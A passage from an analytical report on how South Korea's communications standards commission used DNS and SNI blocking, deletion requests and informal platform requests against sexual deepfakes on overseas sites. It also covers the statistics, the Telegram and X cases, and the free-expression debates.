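The sample cannot support that last claim. A few entertainers appeared in a very large number of videos, and the most targeted person appeared in 1,595, more than two and a half times the number of items in the KCSC's K-pop action. The nationality of an unknown woman in a fake video would also be hard to establish, so a count by nationality is likely to overrepresent famous people. Security Hero's figure is reasonable evidence that Korean entertainers were heavily targeted on open websites, which fits what the KCSC's monitoring found in 2021. It provides almost no evidence about students whose classmates shared fake images of them in closed chatrooms, because a survey of public sites would have missed those images.

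## What could blocking achieve against overseas sites?

Access blocking could make a deepfake hard to open in Korea, often within about a day of the KCSC seeing it, but it could not remove the file. Nearly all the sites the KCSC acted against were abroad, so blocking was usually its only measure.

### How a block works

Korean internet providers used two main methods, both of which interfere with the connection between a viewer and a site.

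The older method blocks sites by domain name. When someone types in a site's name, their device looks up the server's numerical address in a directory called the Domain Name System. If the name is on the provider's block list, the directory returns a response that the site is blocked or doesn't exist (Lee and Lee, 2020, *A Content-blocking Framework for Harmful Media Regulation*).

The newer method works on sites that encrypt their traffic. The provider can't read the pages a viewer requests from such a site, but it can usually see the site's name. One server often hosts many sites, so the browser has to send the site's name as the secure connection opens. According to New America's *South Korea's New Tool for Filtering Illegal Internet Content* (2019), this message, called Server Name Indication, is sent unencrypted. The provider checks the name against its list and cuts the connection if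 it finds a match.

Korean providers added this second method in February 2019. Aju Daily reported that the first targets were 776 gambling sites, 96 pornography sites and 11 copyright-infringing sites. The Jakarta Post's *Korea's peeping tom dilemma* (2019) reported that people who tried to open them saw only the error message "This site can't be reached", whereas earlier blocks had sent them to a warning page with the seals of the KCSC and the police.

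A block could cover most of the country quickly because three companies held about 91% of the fixed-line internet market at the end of 2022, according to figures in Freedom House's *South Korea*. But the government acknowledged in 2019 that determined viewers could get around both blocking methods.

An internet provider can block a single page on an unencrypted site because it can read the page's full address. On an encrypted site, it can see only the site's name, so it has to block the whole site or leave the page open. This limit matters little when the whole site is devoted to illegal pornography, but it is a serious problem when the page is on a social media platform.

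### One video on three sites

Suppose someone uploads a sexual deepfake to three overseas services. Sites A and B are pornography sites whose operators ignore the KCSC, and C is a large social media platform. The table shows which copies people can open on an ordinary connection after each step.

| Step | Viewer in Korea | Viewer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | A, B and C | A, B and C |
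| Korean providers block A | B and C | A, B and C |
| Korean providers block B | C | A, B and C |
| C deletes its copy after an informal request | None | A and B |
| A moves to a new address | A | A and B |

The two blocks do not affect the viewer abroad. Only C's deletion removes a copy for everyone, and it would not appear among the KCSC's correction requests because the request was informal. Once A moves to a new address, the KCSC has to find it and start again. Anyone who saved the video earlier can also upload it to a fourth site.

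Blocking would probably help a private individual in Korea more than a famous singer. The people most likely to recognise a student are her classmates, relatives and neighbours, and most of them use Korean internet providers. A K-pop singer has many viewers abroad, whom a Korean block does not affect. The difference is only one of degree, because a classmate looking for the video may be willing to bypass the block.

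The KCSC's figures can't settle how much viewing its blocks prevented, because they count requests rather than views.

### Deletions and blocks

From January 2018 to August 2020, according to Koo, the KCSC recorded 67,791 blocks of digital sex crime information and 148 deletions, all from servers in Korea. For 2019 to August 2023, The Asia Business Daily reported 183,489 blocks and 509 deletions. Most of these cases concerned illegal filming rather than deepfakes. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count many cases twice.

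Deletions were under 0.3% of the total in both periods. The higher figure for the second period is not good evidence that foreign operators had become more cooperative. Freedom House gives 440 deletions for 2022 alone, which leaves only 69 for the other three years and eight months. A batch of material on one Korean service could have caused the 2022 spike, though this is a guess.

Even in 2022, deletions made up only 0.8% of the KCSC's measures against digital sex crime, compared with 26% of its measures against the illegal promotion of food and medicine. The commission had the same formal powers in both areas, and could obtain thousands of deletions in the second. This was probably because many of the sellers used Korean services, while people sharing sexual material mostly used foreign ones.

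The pattern continued into 2024. From January to July, the KCSC made 42,407 requests against digital sex crime information, of which 42,138 concerned overseas illegal sites or file-sharing services, The Asia Business Daily reported. Another 188 concerned X (formerly Twitter), 78 concerned Telegram, and the remaining three were for deletions on Naver, a Korean web portal.

### Deepfakes on X, Telegram and other sites

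*Telegram Access Block Measures Remain Limited to Dozens Over Several Years* (The Asia Business Daily, 2024) gives separate figures for deepfakes. By its count, blocks against Telegram rose from 13 in 2022 to 38 in 2023, while those against X fell from 484 to 354 and those against "other platforms" rose from 3,574 to 7,187.

That last label must be wrong, because 3,574 and 7,187 are the KCSC's totals for all deepfake requests in those years. The remainder is those totals minus the figures for Telegram and X.

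| Period | Telegram | X | All other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 484 | 3,077 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 38 | 354 | 6,795 | 7,187 |
| January–July 2024 | 34 | 171 | 6,337 | 6,542 |

The article gives 6,434 "other" blocks for 2024. That figure can't be a count that leaves out Telegram and X either, because adding their blocks would bring the total to 6,639, more than the KCSC's own figure of 6,542. The 6,434 may be an earlier version of the total. The table uses 6,542.

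The remaining requests were mostly against overseas pornography and file-sharing sites. They accounted for all the growth in 2023, more than doubling while requests against X fell by about a quarter.

X mattered more for deepfakes than for other digital sex crime material. In the first seven months of 2024, 171 of the KCSC's 188 formal requests against X concerned deepfakes, compared with 34 of 78 against Telegram.

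Internet providers probably could not have carried out the requests against X. X encrypts its traffic, so blocking it by site name would have cut off the whole platform, and X stayed open in Korea. The requests probably worked only where X itself deleted the post or hid it from Korean users. The KCSC's figures may therefore include "blocks" that the commission requested but nobody could apply precisely.

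### Telegram before August 2024

A KCSC representative told The Asia Business Daily that the commission's Telegram numbers were low because many distributors disappeared before a block took effect. They either "blew up" their chatrooms or moved members to backup rooms known as "shelters".

This is plausible, but it can explain only the rooms the KCSC had already found. Since its staff monitored only public material, they would have missed many closed rooms, however long those rooms lasted. Matsuo adds in *Deepfakes and Korean Society* that internet companies' legal duty to remove sexual material did not cover Telegram's chatrooms, because the law treated them as private. Kim Nam-hee, the lawmaker who obtained the figures, wanted more monitoring staff and faster blocks. More staff might have found more public rooms, but neither measure would have given the KCSC access to closed ones.

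Telegram complied with some Korean deletion requests in 2020, so Matsuo's claim that it ignored them until the media began covering deepfakes in 2024 is too strong. During the Nth Room scandal in early 2020, the KCSC asked Telegram to act against 133 group chats that were sharing sexual abuse material. Koo reports that Telegram deleted 87 of them, despite the article's title, *KCSC Deletes 133 Telegram Group Chats*. The KCSC's digital sex crime subcommittee held 11 emergency meetings in under four weeks and decided to request blocks against the other 46.

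These were unusually large targets, some with up to 20,000 members and about 10,000 items. Telegram's response shows that it could act when the KCSC pressed it about public rooms during a national scandal, but not that it cooperated routinely. The handful of deepfake cases in 2022 and 2023 suggests that the KCSC had no regular way of dealing with the app.

### Foreign operators and Korean law

Two lawmakers from the People Power Party criticised the KCSC's reliance on blocking. In 2020, Heo Eun-ah called it "a mere stopgap measure" because the material kept circulating on foreign servers. According to Koo, the KCSC replied that Korean law did not apply to overseas providers and that it urgently needed a system for cooperating with them. Three years later, Kim Byung-wook made much the same complaint, adding that until someone deleted the material, victims would live in fear of it spreading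 again.

Both sides agreed that the files stayed online but disagreed about whether the KCSC could have done anything more. Heo wanted technical measures against redistribution and a permanent arrangement with foreign companies. The KCSC's chairman, Kang Sang-hyun, had asked in March 2020 for a law requiring overseas operators to delete or block digital sex crime material at the commission's request.

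Such a law would have helped more against some companies than others. Google and Meta earn money in Korea and have local staff, so Korean authorities can put pressure on them. An anonymous pornography site with no office, bank account or named owner in Korea has much less to lose. Even with a new legal duty in place, the KCSC would still not know who ran the site or have any way to collect a fine.

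Korean police could seize servers inside the country and shut down sites whose operators they could reach. They could ask foreign police for help with servers abroad, but New America describes that process as complicated and usually very slow. A block within a day was worth having when the alternative was months of waiting, though it was fair to call it a "stopgap".

### Asking platforms to delete material themselves

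The KCSC's main alternative to blocking was to send platforms informal requests, known as self-regulation requests. These grew from 955 in 2015 to 10,119 in 2019 (Koo, 2020, *Over 7,000 Sexual Crime Reports Posted on Overseas Platforms*). Between 1 January and 19 March 2020, the KCSC sent 7,310 requests to Google, YouTube, Instagram, Twitter and Facebook.

Koo reports that overseas platforms deleted only 32% of the digital sex crime material the KCSC asked them about, a figure from the lawmaker Park Kwang-on. The article presents this as a failure, and it was one for the people in the other 68%. Still, informal requests, which could not compel anyone, removed far more material than the formal procedure did. If the 32% rate applied to those 7,310 requests, platforms deleted about 2,300 items in eleven weeks, while formal requests had produced 148 deletions in two years and eight months.

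Overseas pornography and file-sharing sites accounted for 99% of the KCSC's formal requests in 2024. That count excludes material that platforms deleted after informal requests, so these sites made up less than 99% of the KCSC's work. The fall in formal requests against X could mean that the KCSC was settling more cases with X informally, though no published figure confirms this.

The approach was weak because it depended on the company's cooperation. Large platforms have rules against non-consensual sexual images, and advertisers who care about them. The KCSC found most deepfakes on sites that make their money from such images and have no such rules or advertisers.

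### Could the KCSC block too much?

Free-expression groups, by contrast, argued that an administrative body should have to go to court before deciding what people could read, and that its blocks could cover lawful material.

The dispute intensified in 2019, when providers began blocking by site name. The Diplomat's *South Korea's New Internet Controls Spark Controversy* (2019) reported that a lawyer at Open Net, a Korean internet rights group, feared the government would choose which sites to block according to its own tastes. About 195,000 people signed a petition against the policy within days. The KCC replied that the site name was unencrypted and so not a protected secret, and that the system worked mechanically, like a spam filter. That answers the charge of eavesdropping better than that of censorship, because a mechanical filter can still enforce a bad list.

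Some whole-site blocks were disputed. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) describes how the KCSC blocked an entire adult cartoon service in 2015 because it considered part of the content obscene, then reversed the block two days later after a public outcry. The 2017 ruling that limited whole-site blocks almost certainly concerned North Korea Tech, a website run by the British journalist Martyn Williams, who won his case that year.

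The KCSC also blocked Women on Web, a Canadian organisation that provides information about contraception and abortion. The commission reportedly took less than a minute to decide in March 2019, and it renewed the block in December 2021 after the site changed its address. Women on Web sued and lost in October 2023, according to Open Net's *Administrative Lawsuit Lost Over Blocking of Abortion Information Website* (2023). Whether this was over-blocking depends on whether one accepts the court's view.

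The KCSC had no consistent test for blocking a whole site. Yoon cites research on two standards it had used. One allowed it to block a site if at least 70% of the content was illegal, while under the other, any illegal content could make the whole site an "illegal space". The second standard could justify blocking almost any large platform. The KCSC also did not publish a list of blocked sites, so outsiders struggled to check its choices.

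The main defence of blocking without a court hearing was that victims needed speed. A hearing for each address would give people days or weeks to copy a video, and in 2023 there would have been 7,187 hearings for deepfakes alone. Korean women's groups had asked the government to improve its ability to block illegal sites. But a commission could act quickly and still be subject to judicial oversight if a court reviewed its decisions soon after it blocked a site. Korean law let people challenge a request in court, but only if they knew about it and had the means to sue.

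The free-expression objection is much weaker for sexual deepfakes than for political or medical information. The disputed cases above involved cartoons, journalism and abortion, not deepfakes. Article 14-2 also gave the KCSC a fairly narrow test, based on the will of the person depicted. Even the 2019 petitioner agreed that the government should stop revenge pornography. Open Net's *Regretting the Constitutional Court's Decision Upholding the “Nth Room Prevention Act”* (2026) accepts that illegal filming does devastating harm, but opposes a rule that makes platforms check uploads against material the KCSC has judged illegal.

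Two parts of the objection still apply. When KCSC staff found a deepfake themselves, they could be wrong about whether the subject had consented. Blocking an encrypted site also meant blocking everything on it. Blocking a site made up of illegal pornography would block little lawful material, but blocking X would have blocked an enormous amount. That is presumably why X stayed open and some deepfakes on it stayed visible.

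### Which limits lasted

Telegram became more cooperative once the 2024 crisis began. By early September, it had apologised to the KCSC and removed 25 videos at the commission's request, DW's *South Korea* (2024) reported. In 2025, Naver, Google, Kakao, Meta and other large companies deleted or blocked about 141,000 items of illegal sexual content, according to Kim's *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (2026).

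Kim Byung-joon, who led the commission's team against the spread of sexual deepfakes, said in August 2026 that "compliance is rare" when the commission asked overseas sites to remove content, and that it had no practical way to compel them (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). The commission was still asking Korean providers to block the sites instead.

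That month, the government said it planned to consider letting investigators hack into websites with illegally filmed sexual material and delete the material themselves. It had identified 34,628 such sites, of which 6,683 were still active, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to allow lawful hacking by investigators*.
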